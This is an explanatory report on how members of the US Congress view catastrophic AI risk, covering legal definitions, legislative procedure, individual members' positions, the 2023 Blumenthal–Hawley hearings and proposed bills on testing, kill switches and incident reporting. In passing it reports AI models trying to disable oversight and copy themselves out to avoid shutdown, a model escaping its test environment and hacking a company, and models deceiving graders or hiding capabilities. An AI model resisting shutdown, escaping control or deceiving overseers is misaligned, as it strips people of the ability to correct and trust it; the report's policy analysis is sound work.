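# How Members of Congress View Catastrophic AI Risk

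## What catastrophic AI risk means and how Congress acts on it

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have debated whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death or escape human control, and what the federal government should do to prevent it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Opponents say a pause would stunt innovation and weaken the country in its race with China. A bipartisan group of House members wants narrower safety rules. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (December 2026) describes all three positions. Congress has held many hearings on these questions but has enacted little binding law.

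### The terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI, through misuse or accident, causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems. It includes existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to shape its future.

Congress wrote its own definitions of these terms into law in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of that year's defense act. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The second definition is narrower than common usage in AI debates because it leaves out a future in which people survive under AI systems they can no longer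 overrule. Congress included pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies among its examples, but did not name AI. It also ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on such risks within a year and every ten years after that, a long interval given how much AI changes from month to month.

A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe through misuse, without anyone losing control of the model, because it does what its user asks. Some test results support this worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing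 to rule out such help is weaker evidence than showing that the models provide it.

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own over many steps, might instead resist when its operators try to switch it off. If it succeeds, the operators lose control, meaning they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system that acts against their intentions. The harm depends on what the agent can reach and how long it keeps going. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grades such events by severity and persistence. The mildest grade, "deviation", covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. An agent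 that ignores one shutdown command before an engineer cuts its power belongs at the mild end, but the same behavior in a system that runs a power grid might be more severe.

The harm from a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm can be fatal and can justify a law, but it is not catastrophic in the sense used here, because it falls on individuals and leaves vital systems intact. Bengio and colleagues cite press accounts of isolated cases of psychosis or suicide involving chatbot use, but find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Congress often takes up these subjects together. Newsweek noted that pending bills deal with cyberattacks, superintelligence and the well-being of minors who use AI. A member's support for protecting children from chatbots therefore reveals little about whether that member expects AI to escape human control.

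Specialists have no settled definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Researchers also differ on whether the loss is close to irreversible. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, define the term very broadly in their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill lists seven kinds of behavior, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario", and only the last item mentions harm to humanity. The list includes subverting a shutdown mechanism and deviating from rules that a system's operators have set. Read literally, the second of these covers a customer-service chatbot that gives a refund against company policy.

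There is a case for such a broad scope, because the bill's purpose is to have the government test AI systems and collect data, and small failures may be early signs of larger ones. The drawback, which Stix and colleagues warn about, is that officials may "cry wolf" over minor malfunctions and make the severe scenarios easier to dismiss.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Members use the term loosely, and Congress has already used it in a law. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The definitions subsection in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem"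 but not AGI.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Bills in Congress set a lower threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition requires that an AI can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance in most domains, and could potentially modify itself in ways that plausibly get around human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, defines superintelligence more broadly, as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or has the capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most researchers would call an AI that only equaled people across a broad range of work AGI, but the Sanders–Casar wording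 would classify it as superintelligence. Two members who oppose "superintelligence" may therefore want to stop quite different systems.

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. People fear it mainly because it could make AI too capable for anyone to test or restrain. Bengio and colleagues name it as one way AI progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. In a letter of November 19, 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, urged colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

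### How a concern becomes law

Congress has two chambers. The House of Representatives has 435 members with two-year terms, and the Senate has 100, two from each state, with six-year terms. A bill becomes federal law when both chambers pass the same text and, in most cases, the president signs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual stages and notes that many bills do not follow them in order.

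A concern often first comes up at a committee hearing. The committee invites witnesses, who speak briefly, submit longer written statements and answer questions from each member in turn. Hearings don't have to be about a bill, and most bills can advance without a hearing. They put warnings on the record and draw press attention, but they don't change the law.

Any member of Congress, but no one else, can introduce a bill. Other members can cosponsor it to show support, but this doesn't oblige anyone to schedule a vote. In the House, the Speaker, who leads the chamber, then refers the bill to every committee whose subject covers part of it. A Senate bill almost always goes only to the committee that handles its main subject. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley introduced it.

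The committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, holds most of the power at this stage. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair chooses which ones to take up. If the chair chooses a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Otherwise, the bill usually goes no further. The chair doesn't have to give a reason, and no member has to vote against the bill.

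A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, but it may never get a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. More contested bills normally go through the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four. That committee sets the terms of debate, and the bill can then pass by a simple majority, so a united majority party needs no votes from the minority.

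The Senate gives its minority far more power. Senators can debate most questions without limit, and a simple majority cannot cut them off. To end debate, at least 16 senators must sign a motion, and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, must vote for it. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. A bill needs only a majority to pass, but when all seats are filled, 41 senators can keep it from reaching a final vote by refusing to end debate. Supporters often need 60 votes just to bring the bill up.

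The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent. If no senator objects, it can take up a bill at once and pass it without a recorded vote. A single objection blocks this, and a senator who tells the leader in advance that an objection is coming has placed a "hold". Supporters can still pursue a bill that is under a hold, but only through the slower process, which takes days of floor time that the Senate may want for something else.

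The majority leader largely decides how to spend that time. By custom, the leader makes the motion to bring up a bill, and a leader who declines to do so can leave it on the calendar until the Congress ends. In his November letter to the two candidates for the post, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Hickenlooper wrote that the next leader would play "an outsized role" and asked that the winner arrive with a plan for AI regulation on the first day. Senate Democrats chose Schumer on December 1, by a reported 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

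Committee chairs and party leaders can stop a bill by doing nothing, so most opposition to AI bills does not appear in the voting record. Much of the evidence about members' views has to come from their speeches, questions and cosponsorships.

When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to negotiate a single text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Congress rarely manages this, so a president's known opposition shapes bills well before they reach the White House.

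Members who cannot get floor time for their own bills try to attach them to the annual defense act, which passes nearly every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describe it as one of the few "must-pass" bills and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version for fiscal year 2026. Congress enacted both the 2022 definitions of catastrophic risk and the Pentagon's AGI committee through defense acts.

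### The committees that claim AI

No standing committee has sole jurisdiction over AI. In the Senate, the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee has a broad claim through its authority over interstate commerce, consumer products and technical standards. It received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, even though the Department of Energy would run the bill's testing program. The Judiciary Committee covers crime, competition and who can sue whom when an AI system causes harm. The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee covers disasters and how federal agencies operate, and it is one of the committees that receive the report on catastrophic risk under the 2022 act.

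In the House, Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection and most commercial regulation, so it would normally handle a bill that imposes duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The Science, Space, and Technology Committee oversees federal research and the government's work on technical standards. The House also has a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the Select Committee on China. Select committees are often temporary, and this one can investigate, hold hearings and publish recommendations but cannot send bills to the floor.

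A bill's wording helps determine which committee chair decides whether it advances. A House bill that combines safety testing, liability and research funding may need several committees to cooperate, and each can delay its portion. This division of authority is part of the background to proposals from Hickenlooper and from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, for a new committee on AI.

### Party control, 2023 to 2027

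Each Congress lasts two years, and the majority in each chamber takes the committee chairs and controls the agenda.

| Congress | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118th (January 2023 to January 2025) | Republican, 222–213 at the 2022 election | Democratic, with allied independents | Joe Biden, Democrat |
| 119th (January 2025 to January 2027) | Republican, by a slim majority | Republican, 53–47 | Donald Trump, Republican, from January 20, 2025 |
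| 120th (from January 2027) | Democratic, at least 258 of 435 seats | Democratic, 56–44 | Donald Trump, Republican |

The House figure for the new Congress comes from the Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and the Senate figure from NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026).

From January, Democrats will be able to hold hearings, mark up bills and pass them through the House without Republican help. In the Senate they will be four votes short of 60. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 32 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. An AI safety law in 2027 or 2028 will therefore need some Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it, and many more if President Trump vetoes it.

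Republicans will chair the committees and control the floor schedule in both chambers until the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and a member must reintroduce it to revive it.

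## Members who warn that AI could escape human control

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat in the House, warned about superhuman AI in 2005, 18 years before Congress took up the subject in earnest. He told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that engineers were about three decades away from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. He quoted that prediction to another UCLA class in June 2026. *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, 2026) includes the full speech.

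### Ambition and deception

Sherman made his argument at length in a December 2007 speech. His office posted the text as *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and updated it in 2013, so some of the wording may be later. He expected engineers to use intelligent computers to build still more intelligent ones, "a positive feedback loop" that people now call recursive self-improvement. He thought the danger would come not from intelligence itself but from what he called ambition, meaning a survival instinct and a desire to change the environment in order to survive. As an example, he contrasted his pet mouse, which seemed to care whether he turned it off, with his washing machine, which did not.

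When some people replied that a computer in a box cannot affect the outside world, Sherman answered that someone would always be willing to help it in return for a good stock tip. He urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to develop useful computers that lacked self-awareness, or at least ambition.

An AI system might resist shutdown without any survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once someone has turned it off. Sherman told the 2026 graduates that the most powerful computers "don't seem to care if you unplug them", but there is evidence against this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, includes a statement by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. He said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves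 to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Such tests show that models sometimes try to avoid shutdown, but not that they would succeed against a prepared operator.

Four days after the UCLA speech, Sherman drafted two amendments to a bill before the House Rules Committee. One, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would widen a definition in the bill to include AI that may show "shutdown avoidance" or self-preservation "as an instrumental strategy", or a step toward some other goal. The other would declare Congress's support for research with AI companies on controlling self-awareness, ambition and self-replication in AI.

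Representative Brad Sherman calls his AI Research and Threat Assessment Act the most important legislation he will ever introduce. It would fund research grants and a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Researchers there would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation, and to prevent these traits. His office says in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that he wrote the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. Sherman has held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it.

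Researchers have no agreed test for self-awareness, and an AI could be dangerous without it, so the program would probably learn more by looking for deception and resistance to shutdown. Sherman's claim that almost nobody does such research is too strong, since the tests Chaudhry described are examples of it. His claim that spending on control is tiny next to the trillions of dollars going into more powerful AI is better supported.

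Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, bases a similar fear on evolution. Foster worked as a particle physicist for 24 years and first programmed neural networks, the type of software behind today's AI, at the Fermilab physics laboratory in the 1990s. He has pointed out that many survival strategies that evolved in living organisms are deceptive, and he sees AI algorithms as competing for survival too. He told the news site FedScoop that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already showed "behavior that looks like deceptive behavior", according to Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker*.

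Selection could produce deception without anyone intending it. Developers reward behavior that scores well and keep the versions of a model that score best. If a version scores best by misleading its graders, and they don't notice, the developer keeps it. But developers, unlike nature, choose what to reward, and they can test for deception and retrain a model that shows it. How well Foster's analogy holds therefore depends largely on how reliably they can detect deception, which is harder if models can recognize a test.

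Rep. Bill Foster joined the House task force on AI in 2024 and has discussed extinction on the For Humanity podcast, in *The Congressman Who Gets AI Extinction Risk*. The technology bills on his office's *Science and Technology* page are much narrower, and include measures on digital identification, data collection by social media companies and broadband for students.

### A one in 1,000 chance

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, has said that Congress shouldn't ignore the end of humanity when "really thoughtful people" such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worry about it. Beyer does not claim to know how a catastrophe would happen, but he argued that even if the chance is only one in 1,000, "one in a 1000 happens". He was also unimpressed by the reply that people can always unplug an AI, and said he did not want to be calmed down by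 people who don't take the risk seriously.

About eight billion people are alive, so a one in 1,000 chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A law that lowered that chance by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation. A government that spends heavily to prevent much smaller disasters would have good reason to pass such a law.

But the same arithmetic can justify almost anything. Someone can attach a one in 1,000 chance of extinction to many technologies, and nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. Beyer partly answers this objection by citing Hinton, which limits the argument to dangers that serious specialists believe in. Which law Congress should pass still depends on how much a given law would reduce the risk and what drawbacks it would have, including possible delays to medical and economic benefits.

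Beyer's work in Congress has been more conventional than his warning. In late 2024 he said that members of the AI Caucus had endorsed more than a dozen bills, and that each member was expected to cosponsor all of them. He told WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024) that he hoped to put up to a dozen on the president's desk that year, which was far too optimistic. He contrasted this effort with the decades in which Congress did little about social media.

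In March 2026 he introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would undo President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The bill would leave states free to regulate AI but would not itself require any developer to keep a system under control. Lieu was among its supporters. It had received no hearing or vote by late April, according to AI Law Wiki's *GUARDRAILS Act Repeal AI Moratorium 2026* (2026).

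### From a commission to a kill switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree from Stanford, wrote in The New York Times in January 2023 that AI freaked him out, especially if left unregulated. He wanted a commission to recommend how Congress should set up an agency to regulate AI.

By July 2025 Rep. Ted Lieu was saying that "we are now entering the era of AI agents". A year later he told The Hill that he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had accelerated faster than he had thought possible. His office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026) reproduces the interview. Lieu complained that he could not name one law from the House Republican leadership that put guardrails on AI. He also opposed a proposal to override state laws on AI model development for three years, arguing that nobody knows what AI will look like by then. He wanted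 any federal standard to set a minimum that states could add to.

Eight days after that interview, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the government order a shutdown. Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions and controlling transport systems, and that powerful systems could "even resist human intervention". His office cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

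Lieu was alarmed in 2023 and remains so, but he now describes a more specific danger and wants the government to have emergency powers against it. The speed of AI progress and the arrival of agents seem to have changed his view. He still works on slower, less contentious legislation. In 2026 he sponsored a broad bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on technical standards, research and AI education, PYMNTS reported.

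### Two Republicans

Moran came to the subject through competition with China. He sits on the House Select Committee on China and asked about the risks of automated AI research at its June 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. He developed the point in *Open the pod bay doors, Congress*, an essay for The Hill, writing that AI models were starting to do the work of technical staff at leading AI companies and were "beginning to learn faster than we can regulate, adapt, or even fully understand". If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, the people nominally in charge may not understand what they are approving.

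He has called for investment in control systems and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. In June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them. Reportable incidents include theft of a model, attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. Developers could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. PolicyRisk lists two cosponsors, both California Democrats who signed on in August.

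Rep. Nathaniel Moran said of AI, "I want to see it flourish, but not without accountability", according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. In September, several researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned that AI could kill everyone within years. Moran responded by again saying that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

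These positions are compatible as long as oversight mostly means that companies report information. A company could comply with the reporting bill without slowing development. The shutdown bill is harder to reconcile with them, because the government could order a company to take a profitable system offline. Moran answers that AI should keep advancing and that "stewardship" means people keep the ability to control it. He has not endorsed a pause, so he would presumably let a company continue automated research that it could monitor and stop.

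Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, responded to the same warnings with more urgency but less detail. On September 9, 2026, she called on X for Congress to hold "a special session on AI" and the country's future. The House was scheduled to work only four more days before the November election, and Solender found no sign that Republican leaders considered the matter pressing.

Her post does not mention extinction, loss of control or any particular law. The timing suggests that the researchers' warnings prompted it, but a session on the country's future could just as well have dealt with jobs or China. The post is good evidence that a Republican wanted Congress to act quickly, but we can infer little from it about what she thinks AI might do.

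### Loss of control and misuse

Sherman worries almost exclusively about loss of control. His office says his bill is about AI that becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, not AI "as a tool in human hands." Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has warned instead that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. Sherman's monitoring program would do little to stop that, because it would look for signs of ambition in AI, and a model that was only following a person's instructions would not show any.

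The other members' concerns are harder to classify. Foster's evolutionary argument concerns AI that deceives the people in charge of it. But when he questioned bank regulators about Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026, he stressed that it had already found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in trusted software, according to his office. Hackers could exploit such flaws with a model that obeys them. Beyer's one-in-1,000 figure covers any route to extinction, though his impatience with talk of unplugging AI suggests that he has loss of control in mind.

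Lieu and Moran worry about both loss of control and misuse. Moran's list of reportable incidents includes both resistance to shutdown and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Lieu's office justified the shutdown bill by citing the OpenAI model's escape, which is a failure of control, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's models, which is mainly a danger if people misuse it. An off switch could help in either case if the developer still runs the model on its own computers, but it would not stop a stolen copy. Addressing both dangers in one bill also makes political sense, because a member who finds rogue AI far-fetched may still vote for a bill that helps against terrorists and hackers.

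### Does technical training explain concern?

These members may fear AI because they understand the technology. Foster and Lieu fit this explanation well. Beyer, who is studying machine learning at George Mason University, seems to fit too, but he began those studies while serving in Congress, so his interest in AI may have led him to the training.

Sherman, who has been warning about this risk the longest, trained as an accountant and a lawyer. Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsored the Senate's bill on AI testing, are also lawyers. Moran has degrees in Russian, business and law, according to The Planetary Society's *TX 01 Moran*. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked at a House subcommittee meeting in 2026 whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", SecurityWeek reported.

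Members who know AI well can still disagree about policy. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) from BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, describes Obernolte as an expert in AI. His draft national framework, written with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, contains the three-year override of state laws that Lieu called "a little dangerous". Obernolte and Lieu worked together on AI for years and both know the subject well, but they disagree about whether states should be free to regulate AI developers in the meantime.

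Training also doesn't explain when members became worried. Foster had worked with neural networks since the 1990s but has said he became much more worried only over a recent five-year period. Lieu had his degree for decades before chatbots alarmed him. Both became more worried as AI systems improved. Their training may have helped them notice the improvement, and Foster's clearly shaped his argument.

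Committee work explains some members' concern about AI where their training does not. Sherman based his 2007 forecast on 2003 testimony to the House Science Committee, in which experts predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. He also chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, and he still offers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for controlling AI. Moran questioned witnesses about automated AI research a year before he introduced his reporting bill.

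A proper test would compare all technically trained members with the other members, including those who have never spoken about AI. But Congress has so few scientists and programmers that two or three people could change the result.

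## The Blumenthal–Hawley hearings and bills, 2023 to 2026

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who later sponsored the Senate's bill on AI testing, held their first hearing on AI together in May 2023. Democrats controlled the Senate, so Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking Republican. Both thought Congress had acted far too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. But they feared different things about AI, which affected their questions to witnesses and their later bills.

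### The May 2023 hearing

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had cloned his voice, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had written the words. Speaking in person, he then listed mostly harms that people had already suffered, such as fraud, disinformation and housing discrimination. He said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers.

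The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Blumenthal quotes Altman as having said that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But he then adds, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asks what Altman's biggest nightmare is.

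Altman talked about jobs. He said he expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to automate some entirely and create better ones, and he described it as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery and Marcus also talked about jobs, but Marcus added that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, and Blumenthal thanked him and moved on.

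Blumenthal interpreted the warning poorly, since unemployment does not threaten humanity's existence. But he read it into the record and asked an open question about it. Altman had two chances to say that he had meant extinction, and he did not say so either time.

In his opening statement, Hawley said he didn't know whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. His first questions were about manipulation. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use models that predict public opinion to steer voters, and whether AI trained on personal data would become extraordinarily good at capturing people's attention. His office's summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), also puts elections and company liability in its headline.

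Altman suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for models above a certain capability level. Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level agency, and he wanted independent scientists to examine models before their release. Montgomery opposed regulating the technology itself. Her company, IBM, preferred rules for particular uses, with the strictest for the riskiest. That approach could work well for AI that screens job applicants, but it would do little about a model that escaped from its developer before anyone used it.

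Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

### The July 2023 hearing

Ten weeks later, Blumenthal was talking about extinction himself. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), the transcript of the July 25 hearing, he describes an AI that resists "any turning off" and one that starts a nuclear war over an attack that never happened. He still counted job losses among his nightmares. He said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was scary, and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced their fears. He had decided that the country needed a regulatory agency that would fund research on countermeasures as well as write rules.

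The witnesses that day were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of today's AI methods; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

Amodei concentrated on biological weapons, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such weapons require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, which helps to keep attacks rare. The AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI tools would fill in all of these steps within two to three years. He thought fully autonomous models that threatened humanity were further off. He asked Congress to require tests before release, including by national security experts in government, but warned that the science of testing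 AI was "in its infancy".

The three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. Several companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, which suggests that he was roughly right about where AI was heading, but does not show that AI can supply every missing step.

Bengio was more worried about losing control. He and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He wanted governments to license developers and spend much more on safety research. Because no regulation would be perfect, he also wanted them to set up secure laboratories to work on defenses against rogue AI. He estimated that the right rules might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but this was at best an educated guess, since nobody knew the probability.

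Russell explained why an AI might become hard to control. If engineers specify a system's objective badly, the system pursues the wrong thing. He said social media algorithms, trained to maximize clicks, had learned to manipulate users and polarize societies. The problem is worse with large language models because nobody knows what objectives they have. They learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process.

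Russell proposed a kill switch that someone must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted the government to force systems off the market if they broke certain rules. A company that could lose its product this way would have a strong incentive to understand how it worked. He thought this would direct far more money toward safety than any agency could spend, since investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into companies trying to build AGI.

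Blumenthal was the main senator to pursue these warnings. His first question was about the 2024 election, but he later returned to loss of control. He imagined an AI that decided on its own to create a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked whether the law should require a way to terminate AI systems. Amodei thought that made sense. But Blumenthal did not expect anyone to pause AI development, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

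Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for at least 10 percent, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. Hawley also asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of AI chips, and he entered into the record a Wall Street Journal article on the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT took on workers. His office described his questions as being about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

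Three prominent experts told the subcommittee that AI might kill huge numbers of people, but much of the questioning was about elections, China and corporate ownership. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she was particularly interested in fake election ads. The topics were reasonable, and some bear on catastrophic risk. If China disrupted the supply of chips, for example, that would affect who could build the most powerful models.

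### The September 2023 framework

In September 2023 the two senators published an outline for a comprehensive AI law. They held another hearing on September 12 with Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I.*).

The framework's most ambitious proposal was to have an independent oversight body license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test their models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them.

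The framework's second part, on liability, would let people sue AI companies for harm and make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect AI. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a separate bill on Section 230 a few weeks before the July hearing. Hawley called the right to sue "absolutely critical" because other rights "don't mean anything" if people can't enforce them in court.

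Under the framework, developers would have to disclose information about their models' training data, limitations and accuracy, and users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI. The framework also called for export limits to keep advanced models and chips away from China, Russia and other adversaries. It would put strict limits on AI products for children and give consumers more control over their personal data.

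Licensing was the part most relevant to loss of control, because it would have let the government stop a dangerous model before its release. Liability can make companies more careful, but courts can only award damages after the harm, and no one could sue after human extinction. Export limits could keep a powerful model from a hostile government, but would not make the model easier to control.

### What the AI Risk Evaluation Act would do

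The senators kept holding hearings, including one in September 2024 with former employees of AI companies, and introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year later. The bill applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for commercial use. It defines an advanced system as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many.

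The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This could become a serious weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A model below the threshold might become as dangerous as those above it, and Congress would have to act quickly to change the definition.

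Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, which would start within 90 days of the bill becoming law. On request, they would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). Anyone who refused would be barred from releasing the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

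The department would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind is loss of control, which the bill defines very broadly to include changing safety constraints without permission and pursuing goals that the designers did not intend. The department would test separately for "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge, for instance by hiding what the system can do. Other incidents include a risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries will turn a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The sponsors probably meant that erosion of any one of these three would count, although the "and" literally requires all three.

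Testers would try to break through a model's safeguards with at least the skill they expected from real attackers. They could do some of this work in secret, and outside experts would take part where feasible. Each company would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

The Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and would update it every year. The plan would have to cover test results on self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI research. It would also have to recommend standards and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware, and assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven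 years unless Congress renewed it.

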